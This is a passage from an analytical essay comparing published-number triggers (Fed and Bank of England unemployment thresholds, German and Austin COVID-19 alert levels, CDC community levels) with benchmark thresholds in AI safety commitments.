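The 6.5% threshold was about one point above the 5.25% or 5.5% unemployment that Evans thought the economy could sustain in the long run. He expected that the Fed would normally want to start raising interest rates before unemployment got that low, because rate changes take time to work, and the margin allowed for this lag.

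### Unemployment falls early

The Fed's unemployment forecasts were too high. In September 2012, its policymakers' main range of projections for the end of 2015 was 6.0% to 6.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2012). The actual rate was 5.0%. Evans expected unemployment to reach the threshold in mid-2015. In December 2013, when the latest figure was 7.0%, many policymakers still thought this would take until the end of 2014. Unemployment passed the threshold in April 2014, when it fell from 6.7% to 6.3% in a single month.

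Part of the explanation is how statisticians define unemployment. The rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force includes only people who are working or looking for work. If eight people in a labour force of 100 have no job and two of them stop looking, the rate falls from 8% to 6.1%, below the Fed's threshold, although nobody has found work.

Something like this happened in April 2014. The Bureau's survey showed 733,000 fewer unemployed people than in March but also 806,000 fewer people in the labour force, so the number in work had fallen by 73,000. One month of a household survey is noisy, and over a longer period the improvement was largely real. Employers added about 2.9 million jobs between September 2012 and the end of 2013. But some of the decline in the unemployment rate came from people retiring or giving up looking for work.

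The Fed had anticipated this. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (December 2013), Ben Bernanke announced that its interest rate would probably stay near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%. A reporter asked why he didn't pick another number. Bernanke replied that unemployment was probably the best single indicator of the labour market, and so was a reasonable guide to when the Fed should start looking at others. After that, the Fed wanted to consider hiring, resignations, vacancies, wages, long-term unemployment and the number of people looking for work, which it couldn't combine into a second unemployment threshold.

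In March 2014, under its new chair, Janet Yellen, the Fed dropped its unemployment threshold. The latest unemployment figure was 6.7%, and unemployment crossed the old threshold soon afterward. The Fed first raised its rate in December 2015, 20 months after unemployment crossed that level.

The Fed's change differs from xAI's deletion of its limit on dishonesty after a model had exceeded it. The Fed never broke its promise, since it didn't raise rates while unemployment was above 6.5%. It also announced the change before unemployment crossed the threshold, and it replaced the number with a stronger assurance of the same kind, whereas xAI removed a restriction on itself. The Fed's threshold can fairly be criticized, though, because it turned out to be a poor guide to when rates would rise, which was what borrowers wanted to know.

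### The Bank of England's knockouts

The Bank of England explained the design of its promise at much greater length than the Fed had. In August 2013 its Monetary Policy Committee said it didn't intend to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then 7.8%, fell to 7%.

The committee first considered other indicators. Economic growth is familiar to the public, but statisticians revise the estimates heavily. The Bank of England counted four occasions since 1993 when first estimates showed annual growth rising above 3%. Revisions removed two of them within six months. The most recent data show five such occasions, but none of these appeared in the first estimates, so a trigger set at 3% growth would have gone off at the wrong time all four times.

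Unemployment looked far more dependable. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published it every month, with a lag of about six weeks, and rarely revised it much. The headline figure was a three-month average, which kept it fairly steady. But the margin of sampling error was about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, and the Bank acknowledged that this left some doubt about whether unemployment had really reached 7%.

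Three "knockouts" could cancel the promise before then:

- The committee judged that inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%.
- People's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer stable enough.
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates seriously threatened the financial system and that regulators couldn't contain the threat by other means.

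A knockout wouldn't force a rise in rates either. It would only end the promise and leave the committee to decide. Knockouts are useful for any commitment that depends on one number, because those making it can say in advance what would make them abandon it. A company using a benchmark could likewise specify that it would suspend the trigger if there were proof that test questions had leaked. But the Bank's knockouts all depended on judgements by its own committees. The document concedes that the inflation forecast offered only partial protection, because it relied on the same estimate of spare capacity in the economy that might be wrong.

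None of the knockouts was triggered, because unemployment fell so fast. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7% after its forecast period ended in 2016 as before. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* based its headline on that forecast and estimated that the economy would need about 750,000 more jobs.

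The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) put unemployment at 7.1%. The rate then rose to 7.2% before falling below the threshold. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) gives 6.9% for the three months to February, a figure the ONS published in April. Given the margin of error, the three readings are hardly distinguishable, but only the 6.9% figure ended the Bank's promise.

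| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Latest unemployment figure when announced | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Expected time to reach it | About 30 months | About 36 months |
| Time until a published figure was below it | 17 months | 8 months |
| First rise in rates afterwards | December 2015 | November 2017 |
| Unemployment at that point | 5.0% | 4.3% |

The British error had a different cause from the American one. The Bank had warned that the rate could be misleading if people gave up looking for work, but in fact almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement. The Bank had expected firms to meet rising demand largely by getting more out of their existing staff, but they hired instead. The published rate was accurate and did show that the labour market was improving, but the Bank had misjudged how much room the economy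 still had to grow.

An unemployment rate of 7% also indicated more slack in February 2014 than it had in August 2013. In August the Bank's staff estimated that unemployment could settle at around 6.5% in the medium term without pushing up inflation. By February they had lowered the estimate to between 6% and 6.5%, because many of the long-term unemployed had found jobs. No statistical office can prevent this kind of measurement drift, which occurred even though the ONS measured unemployment in the same way throughout.

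In February 2014, before unemployment crossed the threshold, the Bank announced that it would aim to use up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years and that any rise in rates would be gradual. Markit's *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates* (2014) counted about 18 economic variables in place of the single one, and welcomed the flexibility. Johnstone (2014), in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, reported that other analysts found the policy confusing. Rates then stayed low for far longer than either version of the guidance had suggested. The Bank cut its rate again in August 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, and first raised it in November 2017.

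### Did anybody believe it?

The Bank commissioned surveys to find out whether its promise had changed anyone's expectations. Nearly half of the companies said it had made them expect low rates for longer, but only 23% of households said so:

| Effect on when respondents expected rates to change | Companies (Markit survey) | Companies (Bank's own survey) | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low for longer | 45% | 47% | 23% |
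| No change | 34% | 31% | 43% |
| A rise sooner | 14% | 19% | 13% |
| Don't know | 7% | 4% | 22% |

The table shows that a fair number of people took the promise to mean that rates would rise sooner. Only about a fifth of households could pick the Bank's guidance out of a list. The Bank of England notes that the companies had volunteered to take part, so they may have been unusually interested in monetary policy. People are also not very good at saying what they would have expected without an announcement.

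Economists' forecasts provide better evidence. In a Reuters poll in late January 2014, economists expected unemployment to reach 7% in the first quarter of 2014, about 18 months earlier on average than they had previously forecast. They brought forward their forecast for the first rise in interest rates by only six months, to the second quarter of 2015. The expected gap between the two events therefore grew from roughly three months to 15. Economists had apparently expected the Bank to act soon after unemployment reached the threshold when that was still far off, but came to believe its statement that no automatic rise would follow as the threshold approached. Financial markets barely reacted when the first promise expired.

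The poll doesn't show whether the guidance worked. The guidance may have stopped people from panicking at good news about jobs. Equally, by January people may have found the 7% figure uninformative and been watching the rest of the economy, as they would have done anyway. The evidence the Bank of England reviewed from earlier promises abroad is also mixed. Studies of Canada's 2009 promise, which named a date, found that it reduced uncertainty and probably lowered interest rates, while studies of Japan's vaguer promises disagreed about whether they had any effect.

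Thresholds look better in theory. Harrison, Boneva and Waldron (2018), in *Threshold-based forward guidance*, studied them in a standard mathematical model of the economy with random shocks. With well-chosen thresholds, the policy did better than a promise based only on dates. It also reduced the bank's temptation to break its promise, because the promise ends once the economy has recovered far enough, and the bank doesn't have to keep it after it has become very harmful.

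They add the condition that the bank must state both the values of its thresholds and how people should interpret them. Otherwise the model has no unique outcome, and different beliefs about what happens at the threshold can each be consistent. Neither central bank fully met this condition, because the Fed and the Bank of England were clear that crossing a threshold would not lead to an automatic rise in interest rates but said little at first about what it would lead to. Both wrote a second set of guidance as unemployment approached the threshold. A company that promises only to "review" its safeguards when an AI model reaches some score also fails to say what will follow.

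### The employment condition of 2020

The long wait after 2014 did little harm at the time. American unemployment fell to 3.5% by late 2019, far below every estimate of the sustainable rate that the Fed had used when it set its threshold, and inflation stayed near or below 2%. Many at the Fed concluded that it had worried too much about low unemployment. In August 2020, the Fed changed its strategy to respond when employment fell short of its maximum level, and to no longer treat employment above that level as a problem in itself.

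In September, the Fed issued new guidance that it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum level and inflation had risen to 2% and was on course to exceed 2% moderately for some time. The guidance gave no figure for maximum employment and left the Fed to judge when the economy had reached it.

Inflation then rose much further than intended, passing 5% in mid-2021. Gauti Eggertsson, an economist at Brown University, and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued in 2023 that the new strategy and guidance had delayed the Fed's response. The Fed first raised its rate in March 2022, when consumer prices were up 7.9% in a year and unemployment was 3.8% in the latest figures. By July 2023 it had raised the rate above 5%.

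The way the conditions were combined supports their case. The 2012 guidance freed the Fed from its commitment to low rates if either unemployment fell far enough or forecast inflation went too high. The 2020 guidance required both employment and inflation to reach their goals, so high inflation alone wasn't enough. In December 2021 the Fed acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, but still expected to hold its rate near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment. The employment condition therefore probably contributed to the delay in raising rates.

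The Fed's defenders reply that its real mistake was its forecasts. Officials thought that temporary shortages were raising prices and that inflation would fade by itself. Given that forecast, waiting was sensible with or without the guidance. Inflation also surged elsewhere. The Bank of England started raising rates three months before the Fed, and British inflation still peaked at 11.1%, against 9.1% in the United States. However, Europe suffered a larger shock from gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which weakens the comparison.

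Applying the 2012 rule to 2021 helps to separate the two explanations. American unemployment fell below the 6.5% threshold in January 2021, so the Fed would have been free to raise rates more than a year before it did. But forecast inflation would have stayed within the rule's 2.5% limit for most of that year. In September 2021 the Fed's policymakers still forecast inflation of only 2.2% for each of the next two years. Even with complete freedom to act, the Fed would probably have waited for much of 2021. The guidance seems more likely to have delayed it by some months towards the end of the year, when its forecasts had begun to change.

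The episode is a better argument against badly combined conditions than against published numbers. The employment condition had no number, and the Fed itself decided when it had been met. The 2012 inflation clause would have failed similarly, because it depended on a forecast by the people whose judgement it was supposed to check. Published inflation, which the Fed doesn't calculate, was a clear signal by the summer. Central banks prefer forecasts because current inflation is often a poor guide to inflation two years later, but a second limit on the published figure would have been a simple safeguard. In August 2025 the Fed dropped its strategy's emphasis on shortfalls of employment.

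### When the publisher is in trouble

In 2013 the Bank of England could largely take the quality of British unemployment figures for granted. The Labour Force Survey, which produces them, had an official margin of error and a long record of small revisions. Nearly half of the households the ONS approached answered the survey then, but only about 17% did by the middle of 2023. The ONS had stopped interviewing people at home during the pandemic, and many wouldn't answer by telephone.

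In October 2023 the ONS judged the results of its Labour Force Survey too unreliable to publish in the usual way. For several months it replaced them with estimates built from tax and benefit records. When it brought the survey back in February 2024 with updated population figures, unemployment for the three months to November changed from 4.2% to 3.9%. The correction was as large as the sampling error the Bank had quoted in 2013. A promise that lasted until unemployment fell below 4% would have ended because of the new method, without any change in the labour market.

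The ONS lost its reliable unemployment figure because the people it surveyed stopped cooperating, not because anyone had interfered with it. METR similarly depends on developers to give it access to their models.

The American statisticians faced political pressure as well. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Revisions are routine because many employers respond late, but these were unusually large. President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the figures to make him look bad.

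The job figures come from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, so the revisions didn't affect the unemployment rate. But the same commissioner is responsible for both. The Evans rule in 2012 only required the Bureau to be independent of the Fed, which it is, though it is not fully independent of the president, who appoints the commissioner and had been pressing the Fed to cut rates.

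Under a rule like the Evans rule, higher unemployment keeps interest rates low for longer, so a president who wanted low rates would have a reason to overstate unemployment. But no president wants to announce higher unemployment. This conflict gives some protection against distortion, though only by an accident of the indicator used. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards but also to top a leaderboard has a similar conflict. Even if no one distorts the figures, a dismissal can do damage, because people may begin to doubt sound figures.

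Two months later, on 1 October 2025, the federal government shut down because Congress had failed to agree on funding. It stayed shut until 12 November. Nobody carried out the household survey for October, and the Bureau couldn't reliably ask people weeks later whether they had been looking for work in a particular week, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. This is the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. By the Fed's December meeting, the latest rate available was for September. The Fed cut interest rates anyway, relying on other information.

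The Fed no longer had a numerical threshold by then, so the gap caused no dispute about a promise. Under the 2012 guidance, a missing figure would most naturally have left the promise in force, because nothing would have shown that unemployment had fallen below 6.5%. For most AI commitments, a missing figure has the opposite effect. If a safeguard is due only when a published score crosses a level, and no score appears, the developer can continue without the safeguard. METR's chart of time horizons went without a new figure for at least five months in 2026, and AI changes much faster than the labour market. A commitment tied to that chart would have needed a rule for the gap, such as using a second indicator or assuming that the level had been reached.

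## Pandemic alert levels in Germany and in Austin, Texas

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany and the city of Austin both tied restrictions to published counts. German politicians negotiated the levels that would trigger restrictions, guided at first by what local health offices could handle, while researchers in Austin calculated theirs from a model of the epidemic. Cases could double in two weeks, so officials could less easily wait for the next figure than a central bank usually can with unemployment, which rarely moves by more than a few tenths of a percentage point in a month.

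### From 50 to the emergency brake

As the first lockdown ended in May 2020, Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 German states agreed that restrictions should return in any district that recorded more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people within seven days. They chose 50 because above about that level health offices did not have enough staff to trace the contacts of everyone who tested positive. The agreement required a plan of restrictions but left most of its content to the authorities, so 50 was a review threshold. In November parliament put the same level into law, with an earlier step at 35, and again left the choice of measures open.

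The incidence rose far past 50 that winter. In March 2021 the leaders agreed on an "emergency brake" at 100, but the states applied it very differently. In a draft law, the federal health ministry conceded that the measures in force from 50 upwards hadn't worked well enough to stop the incidence from doubling to 100.

On 22 April parliament replaced this discretion with an automatic trigger. The law, quoted in a Bundestag paper, relied on the incidence published by the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's public health agency. According to a paper from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, the measures took effect without any further decision by the authorities.

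Above 100, a household could meet only one other person, plus that person's young children, and people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had a good reason to go out, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021). Above 150, customers could no longer book appointments to browse in non-essential shops, under the text before the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the states. Schools had to combine classroom and home teaching above 100 and stop classroom lessons above 165, according to the Court's *Order of the First Senate of 19 November 2021* (2021). The government had first proposed closing schools above 200, and 165 was a compromise.

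The rules took effect in a district on the second day after its incidence had exceeded 100 for three days in a row. A district above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday was therefore subject to them from Friday. The rules ended on the second day after the incidence had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row.

The national incidence peaked at about 169 on 26 April, three days after the law took effect. Infections take a week or more to show up in the count, so the law can hardly have started the decline, though it may have sped it up. After 11 June the rules applied nowhere in Germany, and they expired on 30 June.

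An official expert committee reviewed Germany's pandemic measures in 2022 but couldn't determine how well each had worked, complaining that the country had collected too little data to separate their effects. It concluded that lockdowns work much better while few people are infected, and that their effect fades as people become less willing to comply. Those findings favour setting a low alert level and staying above it only briefly. Germany had instead doubled the level by the time it made the consequences automatic.

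### What changed behind the number

The incidence counts positive tests, and in most epidemics many infections go untested. Suppose 400 people in every 100,000 catch the virus in a week. The incidence is 100 if testing finds a quarter of them and 200 if it finds half, although the epidemic is the same size.

Germany expanded testing in the spring of 2021. It offered everyone free rapid tests, and the emergency brake required pupils attending class to take two tests a week. A positive result led to a laboratory test, and confirmed cases entered the count. Testing pupils therefore tended to raise the case count that determined whether schools had to close. More testing also helps to contain an outbreak, so a district might face restrictions partly because it was testing as thoroughly as it should.

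Holidays, by contrast, lowered the reported incidence, because fewer people saw a doctor over Christmas and Easter, and laboratories and health offices sent in fewer results. The incidence dipped shortly before the April law and then rebounded. The emergency brake took more days to lift than to trigger, which gave some protection against such dips.

By the autumn of 2021 about two-thirds of Germans were fully vaccinated, so a given number of cases led to fewer hospital admissions than before. The milder Omicron variant weakened the link between cases and serious illness further. In March 2022 the incidence passed 1,700, more than ten times the April 2021 peak, but fewer than half as many COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. This measurement drift took less than a year and was larger than any shown by the AI benchmarks in the earlier cases.

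In March 2021, the German parliament's research service was already examining whether restrictions could be based on the incidence alone (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, *Zum Inzidenzwert als Grundlage für Maßnahmen zur Abwehr der Corona-Pandemie*, 2021). By June, the state health office of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern was grading districts by cases, hospital admissions and the share of intensive-care beds with COVID-19 patients (LAGuS, 2021). In September, parliament made hospital admissions the main measure nationwide.

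### The court's case for a fixed number

Several people challenged the emergency brake, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) unanimously upheld it that November. The court accepted the incidence as an indicator for three reasons. The incidence was the earliest sign of rising infections. Once officials allowed for the dominant variant, it also indicated how many patients and deaths would follow. And the RKI published it daily in a form the public could easily understand.

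The court asked only whether parliament had a tenable basis for choosing 100, not whether it was the right level, because the science was uncertain and many lives were at risk. In an earlier decision, from June 2021, the court described parliament's assumption that above 100, health offices could no longer contain outbreaks by tracing contacts (Omnilex, 2021). Politicians had said the same about 50 a year before. Health offices had hired more staff in the meantime, so both numbers may have been reasonable, but then the level depended on the size of the tracing teams as well as on the virus.

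The judges counted the automatic design against the law because the restrictions applied to everybody in a district above the level, and nobody could escape them by taking precautions. Several features made up for this. The law lasted about two months, applied only where the numbers were high, and allowed the government to exempt vaccinated people as evidence came in. The government did so on 8 May, about two weeks after the rules began. When parliament passed the law, only 6.9% of the population had received two doses.

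The complainants might also have preferred restrictions to apply to areas smaller than a whole city or district, so that a suburb with few cases didn't face them because of an outbreak across town. The court agreed that this would have restricted fewer people but thought it would have been less effective.

An expiry date is easy to copy. A company that commits to a benchmark level could let the level lapse after six months unless someone confirms that it still means the same thing, and keep the safeguard in place until then. The court ruled on 19 November 2021, one day after Germany's leaders adopted levels for a different indicator.

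### Patients who never counted

The new levels were 3, 6 and 9 hospital admissions per 100,000 people in seven days. Above 3, a state had to close restaurants and leisure venues to people who had neither been vaccinated nor recovered from the disease. Above 6, it also had to require a negative test from many of the people still allowed in, and above 9 it could impose further restrictions.

Hospital admissions are a better measure of the strain on hospitals than case counts, but *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that the RKI, unusually, dated each admission by the day a health office registered the patient's positive test, even if the patient went into hospital much later. The total for any week therefore kept rising as people whose tests were registered that week fell seriously ill and hospitals reported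 them. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* quotes the RKI's defence of this definition as "a compromise between timeliness and data quality". The reports also had to pass through several authorities, according to *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*.

On the day of publication, the figure included only 50% to 60% of the admissions it would eventually contain. After two weeks it included about 85%, and after 70 days more than 3% were still missing. The levels of 3, 6 and 9 applied to the first published value, which officials called the frozen value and never corrected.

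Suppose a health office registers a patient's test on 1 November, the patient goes into hospital on the 10th, and the RKI receives the report of the admission on the 13th. The frozen value for 13 November leaves this patient out because it covers only tests from the 7th to the 13th. The values for 1 to 7 November cover the patient's test, but the RKI froze them before it received the report. The patient therefore never counts towards any trigger, and neither does anyone else whose admission is reported to the RKI more than six days after the test.

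An undercount does little harm if it is constant, because the leaders could simply have chosen lower levels. This one varied between states:

| State | Share of admissions in the first figure | Final value behind a published 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen | Over 75% | Under 4 |
| Germany as a whole | 50% to 60% | 5 to 6 |
| Saxony and Hamburg | Under 50% | Over 6 |

The completeness of the published number also varied with the strain on hospitals. In mid-November 2021, hospitals in Saxony had more patients than they could manage and fell behind on their reports, so the number was least complete where and when a warning was most needed.

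The levels didn't last long as the main basis for policy. On 2 December, two weeks after adopting them, the leaders excluded unvaccinated people from leisure venues and most shops throughout the country, regardless of local numbers. They also went back to using case incidence for some rules, such as closing nightclubs where it exceeded 350.

A model's first benchmark score has a similar bias. Users keep finding better prompts and tools for months after release, so a score that is not updated after release day is likely to be too low, by an amount that varies between models.

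### Estimating the missing reports

Statisticians can partly correct for late reports with a nowcast, an estimate of what a recent figure will be when all the data are in. In the simplest method, if earlier figures have lately ended up 1.8 times as high as first published, statisticians multiply a new figure of 3 by 1.8 to get 5.4.

Wolffram and colleagues tested how well such methods work in real time, before the later reports arrive. They registered their criteria in advance and collected nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Six of the eight models came from academic groups, one from the RKI and one from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Each model produced ranges of likely values for the current day and the 28 days before it, and most also did this for individual states and age groups. The researchers then compared the ranges with the data as they stood on 8 August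 2022, using a score that penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the final value.

For Germany as a whole, most models cut the error of the uncorrected figures by roughly 80%. One from the Ilmenau University of Technology cut it by about 90%. It used case numbers as well as admissions and allowed for delays of up to 84 days. Most of the others allowed for only around 40 days, so their estimates were slightly too low. For the most recent days, which matter most for a trigger, a plain average of all the models did best.

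Nearly all the models' 95% ranges were too narrow, containing the final value less than 95% of the time. The two models that came closest to 95% had ranges based on the size of their past errors instead of on theory. Developers who publish a margin of error for a benchmark score could also base it on past errors wherever later tests have corrected earlier ones.

The nowcasts failed when the pattern of delays suddenly changed:

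- In Saxony in November they were much too low, because the models took the overloaded hospitals' missing reports for a real lack of patients.
- In Bremen in January they were too high, because officials removed a batch of apparently mistaken entries a day or two later.
- After Easter 2022 they were too low for the whole country, and one model then gave an absurdly wide range for Lower Saxony.
- When Omicron arrived, the Ilmenau model expected too many admissions, since it assumed that the same share of cases would still need a hospital bed.

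The researchers also had trouble establishing the true figures. They had expected the data to settle within 100 days, but additions continued well beyond that. Some of the late additions were probably patients who went into hospital for other reasons long after a positive test, so it isn't obvious that a pandemic trigger should count them.

Wolffram and colleagues doubt that a law could easily have tied Germany's restrictions to a nowcast, because the statistical method has so many adjustable parts. They grant that the frozen value was simple and unambiguous, but object that the same value meant different things in different places. A law could have named one nowcast, such as the RKI's, and fixed the method in advance. Even so, the Saxon failure would still have happened, and somebody would have needed the authority to overrule the number. For a review threshold, a nowcast is clearly better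 than the raw figure.

### Levels from a model

Austin began using its alert stages on 13 May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how researchers at the University of Texas and elsewhere developed the stages with the city. The group started from two aims that both sides of the national argument over restrictions could accept: intensive care must not overflow, and strict measures should last no longer than necessary.

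Austin's indicator was the number of COVID-19 patients admitted to the area's hospitals each day, averaged over a week. This was chosen over case counts, which rose and fell with testing, deaths, which came weeks too late, and the number of patients already in hospital, which depended partly on how long they stayed. Few places published daily admissions, so the city collected the figures from the hospitals and put them on a public website. The city was not an external publisher, because it also had to act on the number.

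The researchers then simulated the epidemic. Their model divides the population of 2.2 million by age and risk, and moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, with some of the infected going into hospital. They fitted it to local hospital data and estimated how far each stage would slow the virus:

| Stage | Daily admissions | People each case infects, if nobody is immune | Cost of one day |
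|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Under 10 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | 1.87 | 10 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | 1.45 | 100 |
| Red | Over 120 | 1.02 | 1,000 |

The researchers used their judgement to set the burden of each stage, assuming that it was ten times that of the stage before. A day of red, which could mean an order to stay at home, therefore counted as much as ten days of orange. They used a computer to test different sets of admissions levels on 300 simulated epidemics, rejected any set that let intensive care exceed its 331 beds in more than 5% of them, and chose the least burdensome of the rest. The table shows the chosen levels. The simulations replace the simple allowance for lag used in the AI examples, because they include the weeks between an infection, an admission and the effect of a new restriction.

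Yang and colleagues tested these levels on 300 fresh simulations, alongside four other rules:

| Rule | When red begins | Typical days in red | Chance that intensive care overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 120 daily admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Yellow and red only | 90 daily admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting hospital beds in general | 200 daily admissions | 0 | 20% |
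| French rule | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Rule from Harvard's Global Health Institute | 25 reported cases a day per 100,000 | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did worse than Austin's because intensive-care beds fill late in a surge. Strict measures therefore began late, often failed to prevent an overflow, and then had to last longer. The Harvard rule was safe but typically kept the city closed for three times as long as Austin's. It also assumed that testing found one infection in ten. If testing had found one in five, the red level would have begun at half as many infections.

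The comparison favours Austin's rule because its designers fitted it to Austin's hospitals and aims, while the French and Harvard rules were not designed for that city. The two-stage result is less open to this objection because the same method produced the two-stage rule. Without the milder stages, the typical time in red rose from two weeks to more than nine. A developer that has only "release" and "withdraw" as options may face a similar problem.

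### How far Austin followed its stages

In October 2020 the hospitals told the city that they could spare only 200 intensive-care beds for COVID-19, down from 331, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The indicator was unchanged, but a lower reading was now dangerous. The researchers quickly recalculated and found that the orange and red stages should begin earlier.

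The city didn't announce the new levels at once because it worried that the change would damage public trust. It waited until admissions began to rise, while leaving time to explain the new levels before admissions reached them. Meanwhile, its website showed levels that its own advisers considered too high. The delay did no harm because admissions were low, but a similar delay would be dangerous with an indicator that could jump overnight.

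Under the revised levels, Austin moved to red on 23 December, back to orange on 9 February 2021 and to yellow on 13 March. Intensive care peaked just below 200 patients on 12 January. So the officials changed stages when the rule required it, and the system stayed narrowly within its limit.

Austin's local officials had limited control over what the stages did. The governor of Texas restricted what cities could order, and much of Austin's red stage was advice. When the city and county tried to stop restaurants serving customers on the premises late at night over the New Year weekend, the state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January. The city returned to its highest stage in August 2021, after the governor had barred local mask mandates. Even a well-calculated and promptly announced alert level can fail if officials lack the power to impose the measures attached to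 it.

Yang and colleagues report that by late March 2021 the county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, against 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston. These rates are encouraging, but they don't correct for Austin's relatively young and well-off population. The city's mayor and its chief public health doctor also co-wrote the paper. The fall in intensive-care patients after mid-January may be partly due to people who saw the red alert and chose to stay at home.

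The method assumes that each stage will slow the virus as much as similar measures did before, although people may grow tired of complying. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, which presents the team's earlier two-stage version, warns that an outbreak in a few nursing homes could raise admissions enough to cause an unnecessary lockdown. The researchers checked their assumptions every week and found that, apart from the change in beds, the original levels still worked, even if they were no longer the best possible.

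### Entering and leaving a stage

A rule with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly when the number hovers around it. This problem is worst in small places. In a district of 50,000 people, an incidence of 100 means 50 cases a week. Chance alone typically changes that count by about seven cases (the square root of 50), which moves the incidence by 14 points. In a city of 500,000, the same calculation gives about 4.5 points. The real variation is larger because infections come in clusters.

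Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the US Definitions for Coronavirus Disease 2019 Community Risk Levels* (2023) that US counties, especially small and rural ones, often moved between the national risk levels. These frequent changes could make it harder to decide on measures and get people to follow them.

Germany and Austin each used the same threshold for tightening and loosening restrictions, and relied on time requirements to prevent frequent switching. Austin's design kept the city in a stage for at least two weeks. Germany required three days with an incidence above 100, which was a weaker safeguard than it looks because each day's incidence covers seven days. Three consecutive values therefore share most of their cases, and one large outbreak could raise all three.

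The other solution is to set separate levels for entering and leaving a stage, for example entering above 100 and leaving below 80. A district that moves between 95 and 105 then stays in the stage. The drawback is that districts stay in the stage longer. If cases fall by 10% a week, going from 100 to 80 takes about 15 days.

AI indicators also fluctuate, as when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 swapped places on Epoch's index without either model changing. A commitment could require a safeguard when a model's score reaches 153.5 and lift it only if a revised score falls below, say, 151. The gap between the two thresholds can be wide because missing a danger is usually worse than keeping a safeguard for a few extra months.

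### Did the American levels warn of deaths?

Mokhtar and colleagues studied risk levels set by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2022, the CDC began rating every county low, medium or high based on three weekly figures: new cases, hospital admissions and the share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. A county with at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people was rated high if it had at least 10 admissions per 100,000 or if COVID-19 patients occupied at least 10% of beds. For counties with fewer cases, the thresholds were 20 admissions per 100,000 or 15% of beds. The CDC's main advice for counties rated high was to wear masks indoors, and local officials could decide whether to require any measures.

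Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski evaluated the levels as they would a diagnostic test. They took places that had just moved up to high after at least a week below that level, and counted deaths three weeks later. Xiang reports in *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy* that these places averaged 2.6 deaths per 100,000 people a week. At that rate, the United States would have more than 1,200 deaths a day.

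In later work, the researchers treat anything above 1 death per 100,000 people a week as high, based on the peak of a severe season of influenza and similar viruses. By that standard the warning came late, since many of the people who would die within three weeks had already caught the virus. Lower levels would have caught more of the dangerous periods but also raised more false alarms, which the CDC's levels were better at avoiding.

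How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on what each kind of error costs, and Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, turn this into a rule. Let p be the probability that deaths will be high in three weeks, and suppose a missed warning is w times as bad as a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when p × w is greater than 1 − p, which means when

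p > 1 / (1 + w).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, officials should act when the probability that action is needed exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 33% if a miss is twice as bad and rises to 67% if a false alarm is twice as bad. A single published alert level does not show how the two errors were weighed.

They also found that fixed levels went out of date. The best fixed rules chosen on 2021 data correctly predicted whether a state would have high deaths 83% to 87% of the time. In the first nine months of 2022, they were right only 45% to 68% of the time. A level of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was over 90% accurate in three of the quarters studied, but in the middle of 2022 it was less accurate than a coin toss, because an admission had become much less likely to be followed by a death.

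Bilinski and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the level every week from the most recent admissions and deaths. This raised accuracy in 2022 to between 77% and 83%, and admissions combined with the current death rate worked as well as all three of the CDC's indicators. The method has trouble with very sharp waves, which leave too little recent data near the level. They compare it to a fire alarm because it can signal a surge that has begun but can't predict the next one. In 2023 the CDC replaced the Community Levels with levels based on hospital admissions.

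A public formula for updating a level is a good safeguard against people changing it for convenience. This method is hard to copy for AI because it relies on data from thousands of deaths a week, and there is almost no data on the disasters that AI commitments are meant to prevent. Developers could recalibrate against smaller outcomes, such as attempted misuse or hacking incidents, if they reported these consistently.

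### Who could have bent the figures?

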